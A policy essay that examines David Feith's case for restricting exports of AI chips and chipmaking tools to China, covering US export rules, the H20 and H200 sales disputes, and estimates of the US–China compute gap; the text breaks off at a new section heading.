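# David Feith's case for strict controls on AI chip exports to China

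## Who David Feith is, and his 2023 argument for limiting China's access to technology

David Feith is an American foreign-policy analyst who served in both Trump administrations and now works at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He argues that the United States should deny China advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and the ability to rent the chips' computing power from data centres abroad. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee his reason: computing power will probably decide the AI contest between the two countries, and the United States and its allies have much more of it than China does.

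Washington has not settled on that course. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US technology controls as at a crossroads between deal-making with Beijing and robust enforcement.

### AI chips and the rules on exporting them

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of these are simple multiplications and additions, done in enormous numbers. Many do not depend on one another, so the chip can do thousands at once. Developers of the largest models link thousands of chips together. How useful a chip is to them depends on how many calculations it does per second, how fast it exchanges data with other chips (its interconnect speed), and how fast it moves data between its memory and its processor (its memory bandwidth). A designer can reduce one of these without changing the others.

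Few companies can do the hardest steps in making such chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. In 2023, two South Korean companies and one American company supplied the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Steps like these are chokepoints, because if the few suppliers withhold their product, everyone who depends on it slows down or stops.

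An export control bans sending a product or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to BIS, stating the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Some rules set a "presumption of denial", which means BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually good case.

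BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and organisations to which sellers may send controlled goods only with a licence. At the 2023 hearing where Feith testified, Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, objected that the government could put a company on the list and later license sales to it anyway (transcript, House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression*).

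The present controls on AI chips date from October 2022. Beijing already had a national policy for building its own chip industry, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces to 2014. *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, describes how the 2022 rules cut China off from the most advanced chips, the software and machines needed to design and manufacture them, and the components needed to build those machines. In September 2022, a month before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should hold as large a lead as possible in technologies such as AI.

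BIS restricted a chip only if it met thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, responded with versions of its A100 and H100 for China, called the A800 and H800, whose interconnects ran below the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could sell these chips legally, and they still offered considerable computing power.

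In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test. It also lowered the processing-power threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 on the rule's own scale and added a test of performance density, which is processing power divided by the area of the chip. The density test catches small chips that each fall below the processing-power threshold but add up when a buyer installs many. BIS also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop Chinese firms from buying chips through them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

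The December 2024 update dealt with high-bandwidth memory. Even a fast processor is idle while it waits for data, and this memory shortens the wait by stacking layers of memory and wiring them closely to the processor. According to CSIS, it moves 3.35 terabytes per second, compared with 25 gigabytes for conventional memory. BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E and later generations of this memory, which Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended US jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, because suppliers had been lawfully shipping from overseas factories what they could not ship from American ones.

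The Biden administration's last large step was the AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. It replaced case-by-case licensing of advanced chips with a worldwide system of country tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to keep adversaries away from the inputs to advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had held back from criticising the December controls, but the company openly attacked this rule (Fortune, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls*, 2025). The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025.

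### Career, and the dismissal of April 2025

Feith came to the subject through journalism and Asia policy. He was an assistant editor at *Foreign Affairs*, then worked for the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal*, as an op-ed editor in New York from 2010 to 2013 and then in Hong Kong until 2017, writing editorials on Asian economics and politics. These dates come from his official Hudson Institute biography, *David Feith*.

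He joined the State Department in 2017, first on the policy planning staff, which advises the secretary of state, and then as deputy assistant secretary for East Asian and Pacific affairs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *David Feith* gives the fullest list of his duties there: South China Sea policy, relations with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, security cooperation, foreign assistance and budgets. The list does not include chip controls. In *Trump 1.0 vs Trump 2.0 and China*, an interview with the news site The Wire China, Feith (2026) spoke of the export controls "that we built in the first Trump administration" and credited that administration with pressing the Dutch over EUV machines. "We" refers to the administration, and no record shows that he personally had a part in those controls.

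After leaving government in 2021, he became an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a post he still holds alongside the one at Hudson. He is also a senior adviser at the policy research firm Capstone. Capstone's *David Feith* describes him as co-founder and managing partner of Project Argus, a company that advises start-ups, multinationals and investors on technology and strategic competition.

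In January 2025, Jewish Insider's *Trump’s National Security Council staffs up* reported that Feith would join the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He became its senior director for technology and national security and held the post for less than three months.

On 2 April Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, met President Trump in the Oval Office and urged him to purge staff she thought were not loyal enough. The next day Trump confirmed that he had fired "some" NSC officials. The Associated Press report *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025) named Feith among them, along with the senior officials for intelligence and for legislative affairs. Trump played down Loomer's influence, but she appeared to take credit online.

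Reuters reported in *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge*, a story carried by KSL, that at least six people had been fired or reassigned, but it could not establish why. Different sources mentioned background vetting, leaks to the press and views that Trump's allies found too interventionist. Two sources said some of the dismissals came before Loomer's meeting.

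None of those accounts concerned chips. A possible link to chips emerged in September 2025, when *The New York Times* published an investigation of a deal to supply advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Its summary, *5 Takeaways From Times's Investigation* (2025), says that Feith "had been pushing for tighter limits on the chips", and that after the firings David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became a key figure in the negotiations. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, adds from the same investigation that NSC staff feared the technology would flow on to China. According to this coverage, Feith worked on chip policy in that post, and his removal made a looser policy easier to pass.

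The motive for Feith's removal is unclear. An Emirati investment firm had also put $2 billion into a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family and the family of Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, which raises the suspicion that someone wanted Feith out of the way. But the *Times* presented no direct evidence that the two deals were linked, as the news site Common Dreams noted, and the White House denied any link. Loomer's stated reason was loyalty to Trump's worldview. When The Wire China asked Feith whether his removal had to do with the cryptocurrency deal, he answered, "We don't know, but that's not my belief." He was out of government before the disputes over Nvidia's H20 and H200 began.

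### The 2023 testimony: who depends on whom

Two years earlier, on 18 May 2023, Feith testified for CNAS before the House subcommittee on the Indo-Pacific. The hearing was about economic coercion, which he defined as a government's use of economic power to pressure another into changing its behaviour. He did not mention artificial intelligence. He discussed chips as one of several goods for which one country may come to depend on another, and he based his argument for controlling them on that dependence.

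He granted that governments, including his own, do this all the time, but he thought a rival with China's economic weight and a declared plan for using it was new. In *Standing United Against China's Economic Aggression and Predatory Practices*, Feith (2023) cited Xi Jinping's 2020 call to tighten the world's dependence on Chinese production to deter foreigners from cutting off China's own supplies. He also cited the Five-Year Plan published in 2021, which described the Chinese economy as a "powerful gravitational field". Officials in Beijing call the policy "dual circulation". Feith preferred the term "offensive leverage" for a strategy in which China imports less high technology from other countries, makes them import more from China, and keeps the resulting imbalance as leverage for a crisis.

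He said this could end in a "super-OPEC", a single country controlling semiconductors and the materials for green energy much as the oil exporters' cartel once controlled oil. He also pointed to Germany and its neighbours, which had made themselves dependent on Russian gas. He believed this had encouraged Vladimir Putin to invade Ukraine, and he feared that dependence on China could similarly encourage Beijing to invade Taiwan.

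Most proposals before Congress would have helped the victims of Chinese pressure with loans, guarantees or lower tariffs. Feith thought these worth considering but inadequate, because they would not penalize Beijing for attempting coercion. He wanted a formal trade investigation into Chinese coercion, modeled on the one that preceded Trump's tariffs, and a standing allied body to work out in advance which penalties would hurt China most while hurting its own members least. He cited a calculation by Victor Cha of Georgetown University that China buys over $46 billion of goods a year from eighteen countries it has targeted, counting only goods for which it relies on them for more than 70 percent of its imports.

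Above all, Feith wanted to limit trade with China in strategic areas. He called his whole approach "constrainment". He said containment, the Cold War policy of walling off the Soviet Union, was unrealistic for a country so deeply involved in the world economy. Constrainment accepts that the two sides depend on each other, but aims to make China need the United States and its allies more than they need China. He applied it to the dollar, food and energy as well as to technology, and wrote more about solar panels and electric-car batteries than about chips.

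Feith called the new semiconductor controls a "step in the right direction". He argued that if the government enforced them diligently, they could defeat Xi's ambition to make China a home for advanced chip manufacturing, which would keep China dependent on American and allied suppliers. He also warned against letting China dominate the production of "mature" chips, which the 2022 rules left largely alone. These are the older and cheaper chips used in cars and critical infrastructure.

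The testimony does not resolve a tension between its two aims. A country stays dependent on a supplier only while the supplier keeps selling, and the 2022 rules stopped the sale of the best chips. The aims can fit together if Washington withholds chipmaking machines, so that China cannot make its own chips, and sells it chips that are worth buying but not advanced enough to worry about. Feith did not say in 2023 how advanced those chips could be, and that became the main dispute two years later.

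The condition about diligent enforcement soon mattered. Scissors told the same hearing that the rules were not yet final and that South Korea's exemption undermined them. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, much more advanced than the 14/16-nanometre level at which the controls were meant to hold China. SMIC, which had no EUV machine, made the processor with older lithography tools by printing each pattern in several passes, a slow method that Taiwan's TSMC had once used. CSIS describes an advanced, restricted SMIC plant connected to a less advanced, unrestricted one by a bridge with an automated track that could carry silicon wafers between them.

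In the later Wire China interview, Feith agreed that the controls had been more like Swiss cheese than they should have been, though still very effective on the whole. He thought the broad ban on EUV machines had worked best, and that the rules allowing a tool into one Chinese plant but not the plant across the street had worked badly. An early form of this view appeared in 2023, when Mike Waltz, then a member of the subcommittee and later the national security adviser under whom Feith served, asked whether the Chinese Communist Party was in a cold war with the United States. Feith said yes, and added that American habits of limited, "surgical" government action, though good in general, did not suit a threat on this scale.

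### Does Chinese coercion work?

Matthew Reynolds of CSIS, who testified alongside Feith, gave the evidence most awkward for Feith's argument. He had helped study eight cases of Chinese economic coercion since 2010, and told the subcommittee that the most surprising finding was how ineffective the coercion had been. China got its way with Mongolia over a visit by the Dalai Lama and with the Philippines over the South China Sea. It failed with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Lithuania, and had mixed results with Norway. It is doubtful that coercion produced even the Philippine success, since, as Reynolds said, the country had elected a new president, Rodrigo Duterte, who changed its alignment. Australia moved closer to the United States and joined the AUKUS security pact while China was restricting trade in Australian wine and coal.

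Feith had included this scorecard in his own written testimony and conceded much of it. He wrote that bullying makes governments and companies look for other markets, and that China had found it easier to gain leverage than to use it. But he argued that eight cases are far too few, and that China's real success lies in deterring others from acting. He pointed to governments that have condemned the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as genocide but done almost nothing about it, and to American film studios and executives who watch what they say.

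He has a point, because a list like the one at CSIS includes a dispute only when a government has defied Beijing and Beijing has retaliated. If a government gives in beforehand, there is no dispute to count. Reynolds accepted this, saying that the threat of coercion can deter allies from speaking up about Xinjiang or Hong Kong.

But silence has causes other than fear of China's market. Andy Kim, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, reminded Feith that the world had also struggled to stop the killing in Darfur twenty years before, and not necessarily because of any country's market. Feith offered no way to distinguish that fear from ordinary reluctance to act, and without one, almost any inaction can count as a Chinese success.

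The CSIS finding also applies to Feith's remedy. If economic pressure drives its targets to find other partners, American pressure should drive China to do the same, to the extent that other partners exist. Australian exporters could look for new buyers, but a Chinese chipmaker that cannot get an EUV machine from ASML has no other seller and must develop its own machine. Older chips, and the tools that make them, are available from many more suppliers.

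## The 2025 disputes over selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

In 2023 Feith wanted China to stay dependent on American technology, but he did not say how good a chip the United States could safely sell there. In 2025 the Trump administration had to decide whether Nvidia's H20 was safe to sell. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rules, which limited processing power and density but not memory bandwidth. The chip therefore has a weak processor and very fast memory.

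In April 2025, shortly after Feith's dismissal, the administration began requiring a licence to export the H20, and sales to China stopped. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In his June 2026 testimony, Feith called the April decision a move in the right direction.

### The letter of 28 July 2025

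In a joint letter on 28 July, Feith and 19 others asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to restore the ban. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed first. The other signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency.

The signatories called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". They said that at inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, it outperformed even the H100, which the administration would not sell to China. They credited inference with the recent gains of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Two weeks later Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Both descriptions are partly true, and a rough calculation shows where each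 applies.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory and do about two operations with each one. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 GB. The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes a second, so it can read all the weights about 57 times a second and produce at most 57 tokens. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens. The H20 is 19 percent faster, and its weak processor doesn't limit its speed because generating 57 tokens a second takes less than 3 percent of its peak processing power.

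The result changes when a chip answers many people at once. The chip can read the weights once and apply them to everyone's next token, but it has to do 140 billion operations per person at each step. The H20's processor reaches its limit at about 37 people. The H100 matches the H20's output at about 44 people and exceeds it with more, eventually producing nearly seven times as much.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
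|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Tokens per second for one user, 70 GB model | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| Most tokens per second the processor allows, all users together | 2,100 | 14,100 | 14,100 |

These are peak figures, and real systems fall short of them. The calculation also leaves out each person's conversation so far, which the chip must store and reread for every new token. The H20 has an advantage in long conversations, with 26 GB of memory left after loading this model, compared with 10 GB on the H100. But the H100 is better at processing long prompts, because a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together, which makes use of the H100's greater computing power.

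So the signatories' claim was right for giving long answers to a modest number of users, which is much of what reasoning models do, but wrong for handling large numbers of short requests. They took it from an April 2025 analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the analysis, also signed the letter.

The label "obsolete" is most accurate when the H20 is used for training. Training processes huge batches of text together, so processing power matters most, and a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. But developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and fast inference helps with that.

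The signatories also expected the People's Liberation Army to use the H20 and the models it supports. They pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces adopt commercial technology, and to a State Department claim that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had willingly helped the country's military and intelligence services. Their expectation is plausible, but they cited no case of the army using an H20, and the same argument would apply to almost any good chip a Chinese company can buy.

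They also argued that every H20 uses memory, packaging and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American buyers. They said that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were sold out until the last quarter of 2025. This argument holds only for H20s that Nvidia had yet to make, and it had already made some. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold H20 stock outside China in its second quarter, which ended the day before the letter.

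### The 15 percent deal, and Beijing's response

In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. At the end of the month the government had not published a regulation to that effect, according to Fortune, and Nvidia left the H20 out of its sales forecast. The company thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

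On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and over the following weeks officials pressed Chinese companies not to buy it. The large orders never came, and H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by the software company VectorShift. That is at most 2.5 percent of what Nvidia had thought possible. Nvidia attributed the low sales to politics and growing competition in China.

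Beijing's behaviour fits the strategy Feith described in 2023, in which China reduces its dependence on foreign technology even if that requires some sacrifice. It fits less well with the July letter, whose signatories expected the next generation of Chinese frontier AI to be "built on the backs of the H20" if Washington gave way.

Writing in his own name that October, Feith (2025) said in *America's Self-Loathing Is a Losing Hand*, an article for *The Washington Post*, that the administration had taken a "soft line" on China over TikTok, chip export controls and Taiwan, and that neither Congress nor the public had objected much. He did not discuss the H20 or any other chip. Most of the article is about why the United States had not mobilised against China as it once had against the Soviet Union, which he blamed on a loss of national confidence after failed wars, deindustrialisation and the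 pandemic. He concluded that leaders should set modest, measurable goals, such as a 30 percent share of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2030.

Feith's testimony eight months later was gentler. He praised the administration's stated aims and said its policy on advanced chips had "become less clear". His tone may have changed because he was addressing a Republican-led committee about bills he wanted it to pass.

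### The H200

After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the formal change to January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements.

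The H200 approval went much further than the decision Feith and the others had opposed in July. The H200 has the processing power of an H100 with more and faster memory, so it lacks the H20's weakness in training and is also better at inference. Feith told the Senate that it was far beyond anything China could produce at scale. The July signatories had warned that allowing H20 sales might encourage Beijing to seek more concessions, and the H200 approval came less than five months later. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for it for months, and it is hard to say how much he or Beijing influenced the decision.

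The government collected its 25 percent as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to enter the United States before going on to China. This route has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

A few days before the December announcement, Huang said of Beijing's likely response, "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). Washington went on to approve sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but according to Feith, China had received no H200s as of April 2026. He attributed this only partly to American rules. He also suggested that some in Beijing wanted to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei, and that others were holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips through smuggling, overseas purchases or renting.

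Sales began slowly. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

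In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not say why or whether the halt would be permanent. Around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

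Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought China about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute. (H100-equivalents measure a mix of chips by the number of H100s with the same computing power.) An H200 has about the processing power of one H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would add about 30 percent to that total.

The United States was also tightening its policy. On 16 November, the day before Kress spoke, the administration issued new rules on chips in third countries and on renting them to Chinese customers. McGuire (2026) welcomed the rules as a positive step in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Huang had resigned earlier that month over reports about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from Trump. His return led many lawmakers in both parties to demand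 tighter control of China's access to chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). By early December, Huang was again publicly defending licensed sales.

### The case for selling

Huang's case depends a good deal on software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retuning much of that work, so they have little reason to switch while they can buy Nvidia's. If Washington cuts them off, they have to switch, and they will find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. Huawei also gets the money and experience to make a better chip and sell it abroad.

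In July 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a similar argument for selling the H20. He said sales would deprive Huawei of a huge home market that it could otherwise use to grow and then compete worldwide. Lutnick said that month that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology, as long as they did not get its best products. Officials want to spread what they call the "American AI stack", which combines US chips, cloud services, models and applications.

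Huang has estimated the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, and Nvidia can spend its earnings there on research. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding this market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). In December he warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

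Analysts outside the chip industry have made a more limited case. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Castro (2026) favours targeted enforcement and thinks sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and benefit their Chinese competitors. Not everyone at the foundation has agreed. Michael A. Brown, who listed it as his affiliation, signed the July letter against selling the H20 to China.

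Huang's argument resembles Feith's 2023 case for keeping China dependent, because a Chinese lab with years of work in CUDA depends on Nvidia.

### Feith's reply

Feith answered in 2026 that market share inside China is the wrong measure. He too wants the American stack to dominate world markets, but he counts cloud services, models, applications and data centres as part of it, as well as chips. Nvidia is paid once for a chip it sells to Alibaba, but Alibaba can use that chip for years to train models and rent out computing power in competition with American companies, including in third countries. The United States could therefore win the Chinese chip market while losing ground in the businesses that depend on chips.

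This also helps explain why American companies disagree. Nvidia sells chips to Chinese labs, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with those labs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Each company's position suits its business, so neither is worth much as evidence.

Feith did not estimate how much a given number of chips would improve Chinese models, or how much business American companies would lose as a result. He did not discuss CUDA in his reply on market share. He separately rejected the objection that controls speed up China's own chip industry. He also did not name a chip he would be content to sell, though his approval of the April 2025 ban implies it would have to be weaker than the H20.

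Much depends on whether Nvidia chips sold in China replace Huawei chips or add to the country's supply. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's chips add their full computing power to China's total without reducing Huawei's sales. If Huawei has unsold chips, competition from Nvidia takes revenue and users from it. A drop in Huawei's orders or prices as Nvidia's deliveries rose would support Huang's argument. Evidence that cutting off Nvidia had led Chinese developers to build first for Huawei's software, or had helped Huawei win data-centre contracts abroad, would also support it.

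Feith's case would be stronger if the labs that received H200s pulled ahead of similar labs that did not, or if Chinese cloud companies used those chips to win foreign customers from American companies. Neither can be tested yet, because China bought very few H20s after the July reversal and the H200s arrived only in the second half of 2026.

Beijing's actions so far count against the case for selling. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Allowing sales cannot keep Chinese developers on CUDA if their own government stops them from buying the chips, and Beijing is already giving Huawei much of the protected market that Huang worries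 about.

Beijing's refusals have also limited the harm that Feith and the other signatories feared, so far. But Beijing let some H200s in from August 2026, when Chinese companies were short of computing power. It may be admitting enough to ease the shortage while keeping most of the market for Huawei. If so, China gets the use of American chips without becoming dependent on them, and the sales achieve little of what Huang and Sacks hoped for.

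## Does computing power decide the AI race? The evidence in his 2026 Senate testimony

How much a chip sale helps China depends on how much computing power matters. In June 2026, Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power would probably decide the AI contest, and he gave figures for how far behind China is.

Feith's argument begins with what governments can do with AI, which he said makes power "personalized". In war, AI helps an army find and strike particular people and machines. He cited Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 2025 war, and Ukraine's drone attacks on strategic aircraft deep inside Russia. At home, AI helps a government track individuals through their voices, movements, purchases and medical records. Feith fears that Beijing will use this power with no courts or elections to restrain it, and will export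 the same systems.

He then said that talent, capital, energy, data and computing power, or compute, will help determine who leads. He granted that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to mobilize money for AI. But he thought compute would probably be decisive because "frontier AI increasingly rewards scale". A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and its allies, and the ones it makes are weaker. He concluded that export controls can preserve that gap.

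The Israeli and Ukrainian examples barely support the claim about compute, because Feith did not say how much either operation needed. Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyber capabilities may become, is a better example because it came from one of the few companies with enough chips to train a frontier model.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk asked Chris McGuire about that remark in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Under President Biden, McGuire was deputy head of the National Security Council office that Feith later led. Feith took his chip comparison from McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

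McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans. He rated each chip on BIS's scale, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's by this measure, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Feith put the current ratio at "five to eight." The research institute Epoch AI later compared Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and got a ratio of 6.75. Its figure for 2027 is 17.5.

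The gap is growing partly because the Ascend 950 has weaker specifications than the chip Huawei sold in 2025. TSMC in Taiwan made many of the processors in the older chip, after Huawei ordered them through a front company. The 950 relies much more on China's SMIC. Huawei also made its pieces of silicon about 40 percent smaller, probably because larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect.

Nvidia looks strongest against Huawei when chips are compared on processing power. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the better version of Huawei's 950, and Epoch AI guesses that it costs twice as much, so a buyer would get about the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters most when chips generate long answers for a modest number of users. But Nvidia's software gets more performance out of its chips than Huawei's does. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, could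 not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

Feith's figures for output come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The institute expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 (like H100-equivalents, but based on the B300) and Huawei to produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total. It rounded this to 1 to 2 percent, the figure Feith gave the senators.

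"American" here means designed by American companies, since TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. The institute assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power would grow 2.3 times in 2026, and that Nvidia would account for 63 percent of American production. The low figure for Huawei came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output by more than half. The high figure came from Bloomberg, which expected output to grow.

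Later estimates favour growth. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 the year before.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 6.89 million, all American designers | 0.9 to 2.3% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | 1 million chips of mixed power | 6.75 million chips, Nvidia only | under 3% |
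| Epoch AI, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million, Nvidia only | 3.8% |

Epoch AI's figure for Huawei converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents at the Institute for Progress's rate, well above the top of Feith's range. His percentage fits these estimates better. If Nvidia accounts for 63 percent of the computing power of American chips, Huawei's chips equal about 2.4 percent of the American total. Other Chinese designers might raise that by half.

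Much of this output also depends on foreign memory that is running out. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest need foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 ban or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This is the clearest evidence that a control is working as Feith says, because it links the shortage to a specific ban.

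However, a year's production is a poor guide to what Chinese labs can use, because they also have chips they bought before the controls or smuggled past them, and they rent others abroad. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. It calculated that American companies would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese companies in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than 12 times as much if smugglers obtained 4 percent of American chips.

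### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Feith told the senators that Chinese companies "routinely acknowledge compute shortages", and cited a collection of their statements that the researcher Konstantin Pilz published that month. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap might be widening. The Decoder reported that executives there blamed limited computing capacity and export controls, and estimated that American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times the size of China's. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in three to five years.

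Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) reports that the shortage has led many companies to put their chips into serving customers, leaving fewer for long-term research. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", by which he meant computing power more than talent or technology. This account comes from minutes of the meeting quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) more cautiously calls the remarks "widely attributed" to Liang.

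These speakers had reasons to stress the shortage. Liang was raising money. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suggested that the January speakers wanted to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. Still, a company that lobbies for foreign chips against its own government's wishes presumably needs them.

How badly China needs better chips is less certain. After visiting a Shanghai AI conference, the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that scarcity had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Labs still wanted better chips, but they had reorganised their work around the ones they had. One drawback was the time engineers spent adapting models to Chinese hardware.

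### From a gap in chips to a gap in models

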